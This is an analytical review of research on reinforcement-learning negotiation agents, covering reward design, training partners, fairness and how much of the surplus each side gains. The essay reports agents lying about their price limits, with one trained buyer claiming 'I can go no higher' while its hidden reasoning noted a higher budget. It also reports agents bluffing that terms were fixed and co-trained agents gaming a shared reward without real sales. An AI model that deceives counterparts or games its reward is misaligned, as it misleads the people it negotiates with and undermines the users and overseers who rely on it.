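Agreement alone is a weak measure of either approach. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) found that language models reached agreement easily on 160 trading tasks but seldom reached deals that were both efficient and even. Its test for evenness requires the product of the two sides' normalised scores to be at least 0.20, which allows splits as uneven as about 72 to 28 on the efficient frontier. Even so, GPT-5.4 met both standards only 8.1% of the time and Claude 8.5%. Claude reached the frontier more often than GPT-5.4 (21.2% against 14.5%),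 but its deals were frequently lopsided.

In Chawla and colleagues' experiment, a change to training brought the two sides' scores close together. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) includes this experiment in its evidence, but concludes that no training signal can reliably secure fair outcomes and that a separate mechanism should enforce fairness while the agent negotiates. Such a mechanism could block an 8–0 deal whatever the agent had learned, but given Chawla and colleagues' result, the paper doesn't establish that training cannot reliably secure fair outcomes.

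## Was the selfish reward at fault, or the partner it was trained against?

The selfish reward and the training partner together caused the lost deals, and changing either one prevented many of them. Chawla and colleagues varied the reward and the simulated partner separately in Deal or No Deal. When the agent was trained with the standard combination of an own-score reward and an imitation model as its partner, 19.8% of its negotiations with people ended without a deal. A fairness reward with the same partner reduced this to 5.2%, and a tougher partner with the same reward reduced it to 9.7%.

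### Two rewards and three partners

A partner that imitates people tends to accept any terms, so Chawla and colleagues wanted some of their agents to practise with one that would reject some offers.

They began with an imitation model and trained two agents against a frozen copy of it, one with the own-score reward and one with the fair setting of the Fehr–Schmidt formula. They then froze these two agents and trained four more against them, one for each combination of reward and partner. All six agents started as copies of the imitation model. A practice conversation that reached 20 utterances ended as a failure, with 0 points for both sides.

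The own-score agent is a hard partner because it rarely concedes. In one sample dialogue, two copies of it negotiated over a book, two hats and two balls. They restated their demands until the turn limit, and both scored 0. If one had taken the hats and the other the balls and the book, they would have scored 6 and 8.

The researchers then had 583 people negotiate with the agents, one conversation each. The table gives average points with failed negotiations counted as 0.

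| Reward | Training partner | Agent | Person | Joint | Walkaways |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score | Imitation | 5.58 | 4.70 | 10.28 | 19.8% |
| Own score | Fair | 5.20 | 4.59 | 9.79 | 24.4% |
| Own score | Own score | 5.90 | 6.18 | 12.09 | 9.7% |
| Fair | Imitation | 5.99 | 5.72 | 11.71 | 5.2% |
| Fair | Fair | 6.04 | 5.87 | 11.91 | 6.0% |
| Fair | Own score | 5.80 | 5.59 | 11.39 | 5.2% |

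### What each change fixed

The next table shows how far each change moved the results from those of the standard agent in the first row.

| Change | Walkaways, in percentage points | Agent | Person | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair reward only | −14.6 | +0.41 | +1.02 | +1.43 |
| Own-score partner only | −10.1 | +0.32 | +1.48 | +1.81 |
| Both | −14.6 | +0.22 | +0.89 | +1.11 |

With about 100 conversations per agent, the drop in walkaways is about three standard errors when the reward is changed and two when the partner is changed, so the evidence that the reward matters is stronger. The six agents' own points did not differ significantly, so a designer who cared only about those points would have no firm reason to prefer any of them.

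The lost deals can't be divided between the two causes. Separately, the two changes removed 14.6 and 10.1 percentage points, which add up to more than the total loss of 19.8 points, and making both changes did no better than changing the reward alone. The standard agent lost so many deals because its reward favoured tough demands and its training partner accepted them.

Changing the reward was a more dependable fix than changing the partner. Fair agents lost 5 to 6% of their deals whichever partner they trained with, while own-score agents lost between 9.7% and 24.4%. A fair agent has little reason to hold out, even against a partner that always gives in, because once the agent is ahead, taking another point from its partner lowers its own reward.

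Training an own-score agent against a fair partner did not help. When the programs negotiated with each other, own-score agents that had trained with softer partners tended to exploit the fair agents, so training against a fair partner probably reinforced the same insistence as training against the imitation model.

The fair agents' deals were also worth less in total. The two sides' combined points averaged about 12.3, compared with 13.1 for the own-score agents' deals. A lower total is to be expected from a formula that penalises a 7–10 deal for being unequal. But the comparison is imperfect because the own-score agents' averages exclude more failed negotiations, which may have been the harder games.

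### Compromise without a penalty for failure

The tougher partner worked because it made insistence succeed less often in training. This partner, a frozen own-score agent, often refused, so an agent that held out risked reaching the 20-utterance limit with nothing.

The agent received the game's usual 0 points for failure, so the improvement did not depend on a penalty like the −1 used by He and colleagues. The turn limit wasn't enough on its own to produce the improvement, since all six of Chawla and colleagues' agents trained under it.

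### The "invisible hand"

Chawla and colleagues compare their result to Adam Smith's invisible hand, the idea that people pursuing their own interests can also benefit others. People scored more with the agent that was rewarded only for its own points and trained with a partner rewarded the same way than with any other agent. That agent's negotiations also had the highest joint total.

The data support a weaker claim, that self-interest served people well only when the agent had trained with a partner that didn't give in easily. The joint total of 12.09 is only 0.18 above that of the best fair agent, with a standard error of more than 0.6, so the two are statistically tied. The other two own-score agents were just as self-interested, and people did worst with them.

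Training against the tougher partner raised the joint total by 1.81 points, of which about 1.3 came from fewer walkaways and 0.5 from better deals. The person received 1.48 of the 1.81 points. In agreed deals, the person's average rose from 5.86 to 6.85 while the agent's fell from 6.96 to 6.54. The agent had learned to concede more, and the extra deals roughly made up for what it gave away.

Chawla and colleagues also credit this agent with finding creative solutions that help both sides. In their main example, a person who valued only the single book met an agent that valued the ball at 5 points, the book at 2 and each of three hats at 1. The agent first asked for the ball and the book. When the person offered to split the books, it proposed taking the ball and two hats, which gave the person 10 points and the agent 7. This was a good deal, but the agent could also have asked for the third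 hat, which was worth 1 point to it and nothing to the person.

In another, less flattering example, the person offered the agent all four hats, for a split of 8 points to the agent and 10 to the person. The agent refused until it also got a ball worth 1 point to it and 3 to the person. The final 9–7 deal gave the agent one more point but reduced the total from 18 to 16. An own-score reward favors that deal over the first offer, whatever partner the agent trained with.

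### Satisfaction and liking

After negotiating, people rated their satisfaction with the outcome and how much they liked their opponent, each from 1 to 5. They were significantly more satisfied with the fair agents and liked them more. Among the own-score agents, the one trained against an own-score partner got the best ratings, close to those of the fair agents.

Chawla and colleagues attribute the higher satisfaction to people scoring more with fair agents. That can't be the whole explanation, because people scored more with this own-score agent than with any fair one, yet its ratings only came close to theirs. How the agents bargained may also have mattered. Conversations averaged between 4 and 5 utterances with the fair agents, 6.3 with this agent and 8.7 with the standard one, and a person who has to argue for a good deal may enjoy it less. A business that wants its customers to return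 might therefore choose the fairness reward even though the points are equal.

### Limits of the experiment

Chawla and colleagues describe only one trained agent for each combination of reward and partner. Their significance tests account for variation between people but not between training runs, and Lewis listed sensitivity to training settings as a feature of this method. A second own-score agent trained with an own-score partner might have learned something different.

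In nearly 30% of conversations, the person and the agent entered different divisions, mostly because one of them had made an error. The researchers read these conversations and entered the agreed deal by hand. This makes walkaways a cleaner measure of refusal, but Lewis and colleagues counted mismatches as failures, so the 19.8% walkaway rate is not comparable with their agent's 32.7% failure rate in 2017.

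The imitation model did not negotiate with people in this study, so the results show which kind of training did better, but not whether any of it improved on imitation alone.

### A partner that keeps learning

Kwon, Karamcheti and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents*, kept the own-score reward and retrained the partner throughout. Their concern was that an agent trained by reinforcement learning discovers moves that hardly appear in the recorded dialogues, and a frozen partner has no sensible reply to them. The two sides exchange dialogue acts, such as propose or insist, instead of sentences. Training repeats these steps:

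1. The agent negotiates with the partner and learns by policy gradient from its own points.
2. The program scores each negotiation by the agent's least familiar move, the one to which the partner's model gives the lowest probability:

$$s = \min_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t},\, c).$$

Here $x_t$ is the agent's move at turn $t$, $x_{<t}$ are the moves before it, $c$ is the agent's item counts and values, and $\theta$ is the partner's parameters.

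3. The program selects the 500 negotiations with the lowest scores.
4. An expert model takes over the partner's side in these negotiations and plays them to the end against the agent.
5. The program adds the expert's dialogues to the partner's training data and retrains the partner.

If the agent starts repeating a greedy demand, for example, the expert can disagree or end the talks, and the partner learns to do the same. The demand then stops working for the agent.

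The "expert" was another imitation model, which Kwon and colleagues trained on the full Deal or No Deal dataset. They first trained the agents and the partner on a deliberately poor subset of repetitive dialogues. The new method therefore used more human data than the methods it was compared with, and some of its advantage may come from that data rather than from changing the partner. Training the agent directly on the expert's dialogues also made it more willing to compromise, but less able to outscore its partner.

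In simulated tests over 20 training runs, the new agent outscored its opponent by a wider margin than agents trained by imitation or by a mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning. It also reached agreement more often than the agent trained by reinforcement learning alone, and its deals were more often Pareto-optimal. But the differences in joint performance were small. The new agent reached the highest possible joint score in 4% of negotiations, compared with 3% for reinforcement learning alone, 6% for the mixture and 7% for imitation. The opponent in these tests was the same expert that had taught the partner, which probably favoured the new method.

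One sample game shows what "balanced" meant. The agent trained by reinforcement learning alone kept demanding every item until the talks failed. The new agent gave up one hat and won by 9 points to 2. The agent trained on the mixture reached a 7–6 deal, which had a higher combined score.

Kwon and colleagues also had 101 people negotiate with every agent, and the results followed the same pattern. People rated the new agent and the mixture as the fairest and most effective, and would most like to have them as representatives, but they also rated the new agent as the biggest pushover.

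Every agent, including the expert, scored less on average than the people it faced. This margin is a poor measure of success, as it was in 2017, but Kwon and colleagues conclude from it that people bargain harder than the recorded dialogues suggest. This also limits the method, because a partner that learns from a model of those dialogues will probably still be softer than a person. Kwon and colleagues hoped to replace the expert with people, and estimated that 50 crowd workers could answer 500 cases in about ten minutes.

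Choosing the least familiar negotiations was not always the best strategy. When the initial data were more varied, choosing them at random worked better.

### Rewarding the agent for efficient deals

Kwon and colleagues also tested whether a hand-designed reward could do the same job. They kept the partner fixed and rewarded the agent with

$$r = x + e,$$

where $x$ is its own score and $e$ is 1 if the deal is Pareto-optimal and 0 otherwise. In another version, they divided $x$ by 10 so that the two terms had the same range. Agreement improved, but the share of Pareto-optimal deals fell. The researchers think that the bonus was too rare a signal to learn from, and conclude that designing such a reward is difficult.

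More fundamentally, the bonus does not discourage greed. In Alice and Bob's game, the division that gives Alice everything is Pareto-optimal, so it earns her 11 under this reward, while the 8–7 division earns her 9. Dividing her score by 10 makes the rewards 2.0 and 1.8, so the order stays the same. Kwon and colleagues did not test a joint reward or a fairness reward, so we can conclude little about those from their result. The fairness reward in Chawla and colleagues' experiment did reduce walkaways without any change to the partner.

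### Recognising the partner during the talks

An agent could also train once and then adjust to whoever it meets. Yang and colleagues added this ability to the act-level price negotiator described earlier, without changing its reward. The program estimates which of seven opponent types it faces, predicts how that type would reply to each possible move, and chooses move $a$ with probability

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_{\text{RL}}(a)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{\bar V(a)}{\beta}\right).$$

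The first factor is the trained agent's probability for the move. $\bar V(a)$ is the expected value of the negotiation after the opponent's predicted reply. Because $\beta$ is small (0.05), the choice depends heavily on that prediction.

| Simulated opponents | Agreement, before and after | Utility with failures as 0, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 57% → 88% | 0.57 → 0.78 |
| Competitive | 42% → 44% | 0.18 → 0.24 |
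| All seven types | 47% → 56% | 0.38 → 0.47 |

Cooperative opponents benefited a little from being recognised as cooperative. In deals with them, the original agent took the whole distance between the two sides' targets, while the new one took about 89% of it and closed far more deals. With competitive opponents, the new agent closed hardly any more deals but got better terms, taking about 55% of the distance instead of 43%. An agent that is rewarded for its own score and understands its partner concedes only as much as it has to, so the new agent still took the most from cooperative opponents, who were the easiest to bargain with.

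The program identified the opponent's type correctly 69% of the time after six of the opponent's turns, compared with about 14% by chance. But the opponents were programs that changed their prices according to fixed rules, and the training data included a label for each one's type. A version trained without those labels reached agreement with competitive opponents 34% of the time, less often than the original agent. Yang and colleagues did not test either version with people, whose types would not be labelled.

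### Many partners, or one that changes

Training an agent against many partners is one way to stop it from exploiting the habits of a single partner. *Strength Lies in Differences!* (2024) builds 40 simulated users with different personas for tasks including price negotiation, and draws one for each practice conversation.

Training against a variety of partners does not always improve a negotiator. In *IB-RL*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained language models to sell cars by telephone. They counted a sale attempt as successful if a simulated customer agreed to a follow-up contact in at least one of three calls. A seller trained against one fixed customer model succeeded with 78.8% or 84.6% of customers, depending on the model, but a seller trained against a pool of three customer models succeeded with only 64.2%. The researchers suspect that what the seller learned from one customer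 model interfered with what it learned from the others.

Their preferred method trains both sides together, each on its own reward. They also applied it to Deal or No Deal, where each agent's reward was its own points. This is the closest later test of Chawla and colleagues' question with large language models, although it involved no people. The table gives agreement rates for the larger models, with a row for each of the two co-trained agents.

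| Training | With its training partner | With GLM-5.2 | With DeepSeek V4 Pro | With a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed Qwen partner | 89.7% | 79.4% | 59.6% | 56.3% |
| Fixed DeepSeek partner | 86.4% | 88.4% | 86.4% | 46.2% |
| Co-trained | 97.4% | 94.8% | 98.4% | 71.9% |
| Co-trained | 97.4% | 92.9% | 92.7% | 70.6% |

The agent trained against a fixed Qwen model was much less successful with DeepSeek. But the agent trained against DeepSeek did just as well with GLM-5.2, a new partner, so training against a fixed partner does not always hurt performance with others. Wang and colleagues put more weight on the tests against copies, where both agents did badly. The co-trained agents also fell by about 26 percentage points in those tests, so they too had adapted to their own partners. None of the models had seen examples of the game before training, and part of what they learned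 was how to complete it.

Chawla and colleagues tried training an agent with a partner that was also learning, but the training was unstable. When both sides learn, a move that earned a high reward in one round may earn nothing in the next because the partner has changed, so the agent keeps adjusting to behavior its partner no longer shows. Chawla and colleagues add that conversations in this game are too short for an agent to work out what kind of partner it has. The two agents can also develop a private code, as Lewis and colleagues' agents did.

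Wang and colleagues ran into the same instability in the sales task. When both sides learned freely, the seller's reward collapsed after about 25 rounds and its messages turned into repetitive templates. They stabilised training by updating the customer half as often as the seller and by sometimes pairing each side with an earlier version of the other. They tested these measures only together, so it is unclear which mattered.

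A partner that learns needs its own reward, and a poor choice of reward can undo the benefit. When Wang and colleagues gave the seller and the customer a shared reward, the two developed habits that raised it without producing real sales, and success with new customers fell from 89.6% to 38.0%. The successful version rewarded the customer for behaving realistically.

In *Stop Training Against Soft Users*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reward the simulated user both for resisting the agent and for responding rationally, so that it does not refuse everything. On CraigslistBargain, their larger model succeeded with 62.1% of difficult simulated users, compared with 55.8% after imitation alone. When success also required rational behaviour, the figures fell to 25.9% and 23.4%. Chawla and colleagues' partner needed no such reward, because a frozen agent that pursued points for itself was already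 hard enough to satisfy.

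## What do large language models learn when rewarded for surplus?

Language models rewarded for surplus learn to open with extreme prices and hold out, but they still close most deals with the kind of partner they trained against. With unfamiliar partners, they earn more than untrained models but close fewer deals. The main studies tested them only against other language models, so nobody knows how people would respond.

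### A buyer rewarded for its share of the surplus

In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Shuze Daniel Liu, Claire Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B, a language model with 30 billion parameters, to buy products from Amazon listings. The buyer has a private budget $B$ and the seller a private cost $C$. Each message contains hidden reasoning, text for the other side to read, and a formal action such as an offer. The buyer can send at most six messages.

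The seller is a frozen copy of the same model, with instructions to get the highest price it can. A program steps in if the seller tries to go below its cost. For a deal at price $P$, the buyer's reward is

$$r = \frac{B-P}{|B-C|},$$

cut off at −1 and 1. Ending without a deal earns 0. If the buyer offers more than its budget or breaks the message format, the negotiation stops and it gets −1. Researchers call such a reward verifiable because a program can compute it without anyone judging the conversation.

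One of the test products is a cologne listed at 70 dollars. The buyer's budget is 56 dollars and the seller's cost is 23.24, so the surplus is 32.76. At a price of 30 dollars, the buyer's reward is 26/32.76, or about 0.79. Paying the full 56 dollars gives a reward of 0, the same as leaving without the cologne.

Suppose the budget were only 20 dollars. The lowest price the seller could accept would then earn the buyer −3.24/3.24 = −1, and the cut-off gives any higher price the same reward. The paper describes a graded penalty between −1 and 0, but under its own rules every deal in such a case earns the buyer −1. Walking away earns 0, so it is the right choice. In training, the average reward in these cases started at −0.44 and rose towards 0.

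### Deadlock and recovery

The training method was a policy gradient, like the one in the 2017 experiment. It ran eight negotiations over each product and compared each reward with the average of those eight rather than a running average over all negotiations. Each of the 60 training rounds covered 512 negotiations.

The buyer's behaviour went through four phases. Before training, it tended to open close to its budget. Over the first 12 rounds of training, its opening offers fell steeply. From round 12 to round 20, they were so low that the seller kept refusing. The share of negotiations ending in a deal dropped to its lowest point and conversations grew longer, while the average reward stalled because a few very cheap purchases offset the failures. Between rounds 20 and 30, the buyer raised its opening offers slightly and more negotiations ended in a deal. After that, its opening offers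 fell again, but about 90% of negotiations still ended in a deal.

The older agents had much less reason to back down, because their simulated partners tended to give in when a demand was repeated. The new seller's cost made some demands impossible to meet, so a buyer that made the same 10-dollar offer for the cologne six times would get nothing.

The seller's ability to refuse is therefore probably part of the explanation. This fits Chawla and colleagues' finding that an own-score agent learned to compromise from a tougher partner, even with no penalty for failure. But Liu, Chen and colleagues did not train a buyer against a seller that lacked the cost rule, and they started from a far more capable model than the 2017 networks.

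The rule only kept the seller from selling below cost, and above that price the seller was easy to push. The trained buyer closed 92% of negotiations and took 84% of the surplus in those deals. It had learned roughly the lowest price the seller would accept, rather than learning to make moderate demands.

The paper attributes the last phase to growing skill at persuasion. It cites a sample dialogue and the fact that deals held steady while opening offers fell and conversations lengthened. The researchers did not test whether the same sequence of prices would have worked with neutral messages, so the buyer may simply have learned when to raise its offers.

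### Familiar and unfamiliar sellers

On 128 products kept out of training, the trained buyer earned an average reward of 0.766, compared with 0.402 for the best untrained model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning. Both closed 92% of negotiations, so the whole advantage came from price. For the cologne, this difference would mean paying about $28.50 instead of $41.70.

That test used the same seller model as training. The researchers also ran a test with GPT-5.4 as the seller, which the buyer had not trained against. The table shows estimates, based on the reported rewards and deal rates, of how much of the surplus each side received and how much was lost when negotiations failed.

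| Buyer | Seller | Deals | Buyer's part | Seller's part | Wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen | Qwen | 92.0% | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen | 91.8% | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| Trained Qwen | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 0.18 | 0.73 | 0.09 |

With the stronger seller, the trained buyer still earned more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 (0.408 against 0.182), but a quarter of its negotiations failed. Insistence also led to lost deals in 2017 when the partner changed, but this time the buyer's better prices more than made up for them. Each failed negotiation would have to cost the buyer about 1.4 times the whole surplus before GPT-5.4 came out ahead.

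One column in the paper's results for this test needs correcting. The paper defines the "bargained ratio" as the buyer's share of the surplus in successful deals only. A quarter of the trained buyer's negotiations earned 0, so its reward should be about three quarters of that ratio. However, the paper gives 0.408 for both, and the appendix repeats both figures with identical margins of error.

The most likely explanation is that this column counts failed negotiations as 0. This fits most of the other rows, where subtracting the rate of budget violations from the ratio gives almost exactly the reward. GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning, for example, has a ratio of 0.161, a violation rate of 1.6% and a reward of 0.146. If so, the reward of 0.408 is correct, and the trained buyer took about 54% of the surplus in the deals it closed, compared with 20% for GPT-5.4.

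The researchers also instructed the Qwen seller to beg, insult the buyer or refuse almost everything. The trained buyer beat every untrained model in all three tests, but the size of its lead is uncertain because the paper's main text and appendix disagree. Against the insulting seller, GPT-5.4 earned a reward of 0.126 according to the main text and 0.227 according to the appendix, compared with 0.499 for the trained buyer.

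With the begging seller, the trained buyer had an average reward of 0.695 and a deal rate of 76.6%. This implies that it took about 91% of the surplus in its deals, a larger share than it took from the ordinary seller. An agent rewarded only for its own score has no reason to go easier on a partner who pleads hardship.

### Keeping to the budget

Before training, Qwen3-30B offered more than its budget in 10.35% of negotiations with the ordinary seller, 32.4% with GPT-5.4 as the seller, and 36.7% with the stubborn seller. After training, the three rates were 0.10%, 0% and 1.2%. Most of the improvement came in the first few rounds.

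The penalty of −1 worked here. Staying within a budget is entirely up to the buyer, unlike reaching a deal, and a program can detect every breach.

### "I can go no higher"

The paper includes two conversations about the cologne. The untrained buyer offered 50 dollars, and the seller asked for 60. The buyer then offered 56 and said this was its maximum, so it spent its whole budget and earned 0.

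The trained buyer offered 10 dollars, then 25. When the seller asked for 35, the buyer offered 30 and wrote, "I can go no higher." Its budget was 56 dollars, and in its hidden reasoning for that message it noted that 35 was within the budget. The seller accepted 30.

The paper presents this as persuasion, but the statement was false. The evidence of deception is clearer than in the 2017 dialogues, because the model wrote down its real limit just before claiming a lower one. People often bluff about their limits when they haggle, so some users might not object.

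The low opening offer may be less strategic than it seems. The buyer's instructions include a sample message about an apple listed at 15 dollars, which says the buyer is on a tight budget and asks for a price of 10 dollars. The trained buyer also offered 10 dollars for a 70-dollar cologne, in almost the same words. The untrained model had the same instructions and opened at 50 dollars, so training changed its behaviour, perhaps by making it rely on an example that happened to earn a high reward.

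### A seller with several buyers

In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained the same base model as a seller with one item and three possible buyers. The seller talks to each buyer privately. It can send up to seven messages in total and no more than three to any one buyer, so it has to choose which buyers to bargain with. The buyers are frozen copies of the trained buyer from the earlier experiment, which makes them harder to bargain with than an ordinary language model.

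If $L$ is the list price, the seller's reward for a deal is

$$r = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{P-C}{L-C}\right\}.$$

The seller gets a reward of 0 for no deal and −1 for offering or accepting a price below cost or breaking the message rules. In one example, a stroller caddy costs the seller 18.75 dollars and is listed at 34.99. The trained seller sold it for 32.50, for a reward of 0.85, which is its profit of 13.75 dollars divided by the 16.24-dollar gap between cost and list price. The untrained model accepted 19 dollars from the first buyer it contacted, for a reward of about 0.02, and never wrote to the other two buyers.

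The seller's training had no comparable deadlock. The model first stopped selling below cost, which it had done in about a quarter of negotiations. It then closed more deals, at prices near cost, and finally raised its prices. The seller's training may have differed from the buyer's because their partners differed. The buyer began with a seller that agreed easily, so lower offers brought the quickest gains, while the seller began with buyers that bargained hard, so closing any profitable deal was an improvement.

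The researchers compared the trained seller with untrained models in two markets. The second had five buyers, nine messages and a less predictable range of budgets. Its buyers came from three stages of a single training run, so they were less varied than five independent models would have been. GPT-5.1 with extended reasoning was the best untrained model in both markets.

| Seller | Market | Deals | Share of the cost-to-list gap, agreed deals | Reward |
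|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen | as in training | 82.8% | 70% | 0.580 |
| GPT-5.1 | as in training | 68.0% | 18% | 0.123 |
| Trained Qwen | changed | 70.7% | 77% | 0.540 |
| GPT-5.1 | changed | 95.1% | 42% | 0.400 |

In the changed market, the trained seller earned more per deal but closed far fewer deals than GPT-5.1. Liu and colleagues call this "strategic selectivity" and describe the seller as willing to walk away from low-value sales. Refusing one buyer can make sense while others remain, but if the item goes unsold, the seller earns 0, less than it would earn from any profitable sale. The seller lost sales by holding out for better prices, but here the better prices more than made up for the lost sales. They would no longer do so if an unsold item cost the seller more than about 57% of the gap between cost and list price, or $9.30 for the stroller caddy.

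In the market it had trained for, the seller made 99.5% of its deals with the buyer who had the largest budget, compared with 38.2% for GPT-5.1. The researchers credit the seller's skill at probing for information. The simpler strategy of holding out for nearly the list price could have produced much the same result, because the richest buyer could always pay the full list price and the next richest could never pay more than 80% of it. In the changed market, where budgets followed no such pattern, the trained seller's figure fell to 70.7%, compared with 69.1% for GPT-5.1 without extended reasoning.

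This seller also bluffed. It told one buyer that it could not go below $34.99 for a stroller caddy, then sold the caddy to another for $32.50.

*Learning to Sell* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to a seller with several interchangeable products. An early profitable sale can be a mistake in this market, since the buyer might have paid more for a different product. The researchers rewarded only total surplus, yet the seller also became better at matching buyers to products. They report that it matched or outperformed far larger models without this training on both surplus and matching.

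### When reinforcement learning made a negotiator softer

A reward that includes surplus does not always produce a hard bargainer. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) first trained two smaller Qwen models to imitate negotiations generated by another language model. Imitation roughly doubled their share of the surplus but usually reduced the number of deals. Reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1 then mostly reversed both changes. The larger Qwen model's deal rate as a seller fell from 97.3% to 49.3% after imitation, then rose to 99.0% after reinforcement learning.

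Their reward has four parts, each between 0 and 1:

$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{execution}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{consistency}} + R_{\text{utility}}.$$

The first two check that the model's commands are well formed and run. The third penalizes the model for accepting a worse offer than one it has already refused, or for proposing terms worse than those its partner has already rejected. The last is the model's share of the surplus, which is 0 whether the model walks away or accepts a loss.

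Because the reward does not penalize losses, a model has no reason to walk away when no good deal exists. Against one opponent, the smaller model, acting as a seller, made a deal in 0.25% of such cases after imitation and 6.5% after reinforcement learning. The buyer trained on Amazon listings received 0 for walking away and −1 for a deal in these cases, and it learned to walk away. Bergemann and colleagues proposed an explicit penalty for losses but did not test one.

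They also blame this reward for the falling share of surplus, but this explanation is incomplete. When a good deal is possible, $R_{\text{utility}}$ still rises with better terms. With GPT-4.1, the smaller model closed 69.8% of its deals as a buyer both before and after reinforcement learning, but its share of the surplus in those deals fell from 40.8% to 20.4%. Training therefore reduced the utility part of the reward without raising the closing rate.

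Something else must have pushed the model towards soft terms. It may be the consistency part, because a model that accepts an early offer has little chance to contradict itself later. The paper lists the lack of human partners among its limitations.

### Rewarding more than the price

In *Sotopia-RL* (2025), Yu, Qi and colleagues trained language models on simulated social tasks, including negotiation, in which each side has a private goal. Instead of computing a reward from a price, they had a language model judge the conversation. The judge scores the result and estimates how much each message contributed to it. For a result $G$ and a contribution $A_t$ between 0 and 1, message $t$ earns

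$$r_t = G \times A_t.$$

If the result scores 9 out of 10 and the judge puts a message's contribution at 0.5, the message scores 4.5. The researchers calculate similar scores for maintaining the relationship and for seeking knowledge, rescale each kind of score and combine them in a weighted average. A second model learns to predict this combined reward from the conversation so far, and the agent trains on those predictions.

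Unlike a surplus reward, the approach could give an agent credit for a polite question that doesn't lead to a better price. It could also reward dishonesty, since Yu and colleagues note that a misleading claim can help a negotiator get a better result. The relationship score might offset that if the judge detects the harm.

The relationship score measures how a message affects the relationship, while the joint reward discussed earlier counts what the partner gets. An agent could therefore earn a high relationship score by staying pleasant while taking most of the surplus. The trained agents scored 8.31 for achieving their own goals on the full set of tasks and 7.17 on the hard ones. A language model assigned those scores too, so they are weaker evidence of how well an agent represents its user than a price would be.

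*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning among several agents drove models from different families towards greedy behaviour in social dilemmas, where each side gains by exploiting the other but both do better by cooperating. With an adapted method called Advantage Alignment, which changes how agents learn from each other's results, agents learned to cooperate with cooperative partners and punish those who took advantage. Unlike Cao and colleagues' joint-reward agents, they held up even against agents trained specifically to exploit them.

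## How should the objective be specified when the other side is a person?

The reward should measure what the user gains compared with having no deal, and separate rules should cover honesty and the user's limits. A reward based only on price leaves out honesty, how the other person feels and whether the user wanted the item.

### Whose interests count?

The agent works for its user, so the natural objective is the user's gain. Li and Shi (2026) argue in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* that language models need to learn this loyalty because they tend to help whoever they are talking to, which in a negotiation is the other side.

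In their example, an agent is selling a used car for $15,000. The owner would accept $12,000 but has told the agent to keep that private. When a buyer asks for the lowest price, the agent answers $12,000. The buyer then offers $11,500, and the agent accepts, adding that the owner seems motivated to sell. The buyer got the lower price just by pushing. Li works for Pine AI, a company whose agents dispute bills for customers, so he has a commercial interest in loyal agents, but the agent in this example still plainly failed the owner.

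One reason to give the other person some weight is that an agent's conduct affects people who never chose to use it. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it wants its Claude models to help society as well as users, without deceptive actions.

Users may also want their agent to be considerate. Elfenbein and Curhan argue in *The Effects of Subjective Value on Future Consequences* that negotiators care how their counterparts feel. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* experiment (2026), Claude models traded employees' real possessions. One participant wanted his colleagues to think of him as nice and "not a haggler", so an agent that got him the highest price by haggling would have served him badly.

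How much weight the other side deserves also depends on who it is. A user might gladly concede 20 dollars to a neighbour but not to an insurance company. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for agents that bargain for individuals, covers 18 kinds of dispute or purchase. The other side is an institution, such as an insurer or a hotel, in 13 of them, and another individual in five, as when someone buys a used item.

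The objective should also account for third parties. Li and Shi test whether an agent protects confidential information about other people, such as the names of witnesses to an incident. A buyer's agent could similarly fail by showing one seller a private offer from another.

Loyalty and honesty conflict less than they might seem to, because an agent can keep its user's limit private without lying about it. *Claude's Constitution is an excellent guide for humans too*, a forum post, quotes the constitution's rule that Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with, though it may decline to share its opinions. Li and Shi instruct a loyal agent to signal firmness without making things up. The remaining dispute is over how much of the surplus to leave to the other person, which the user is best placed to decide.

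### Truthfulness

The agents that feigned interest in 2017 and the language model that lied about its price limit both learned from rewards that contained no term for honesty. A similar problem has appeared in a commercial model. According to Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, quoted by Li and Shi, the previous version's training included "business skills and robustness against adversarial agents". Anthropic found that this training had contributed to dishonesty and left it out of Opus 4.8, which was more honest but also easier to scam and worse at negotiating good deals.

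Li and Shi see this as evidence of a trade-off that no training method can avoid, but comparing two versions of a model can't establish that. Anthropic removed the whole training component, so the comparison doesn't show whether the same training with a rule against lying would have kept the bargaining skill.

There is also some evidence that misleading people gains an agent very little. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations between agents, using eight language models and seven games. In some negotiations, one agent could consult a simulated user, who had to approve the deal. In the others, the agents had only a written description of what their users wanted.

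Agents earned 13.7% more on average with a user present than without one. They also presented a flexible preference as fixed more often, in 17.4% of negotiations compared with 2.9%. One simulated user described a preference as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", and the agent told the other side it was "non-negotiable". Presenting flexible preferences as fixed was only weakly correlated with earnings (0.08), and outright misstatements had essentially no relation to earnings.

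Those correlations don't prove that lying never helps a negotiator, since agents may mislead more often when a negotiation is already going badly. Some of the misstatements were probably unintentional. The researchers also didn't train these models on a bargaining reward, so removing one would not have made them honest.

### Satisfaction and future dealings

Psychologists use the term "subjective value" for what people feel they got out of a negotiation. Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu (2006), in *What do people value when they negotiate?*, asked students, community members and practitioners what mattered to them. They grouped the answers into feelings about the outcome, oneself, the process and the relationship, and developed the Subjective Value Inventory, a questionnaire to measure these feelings.

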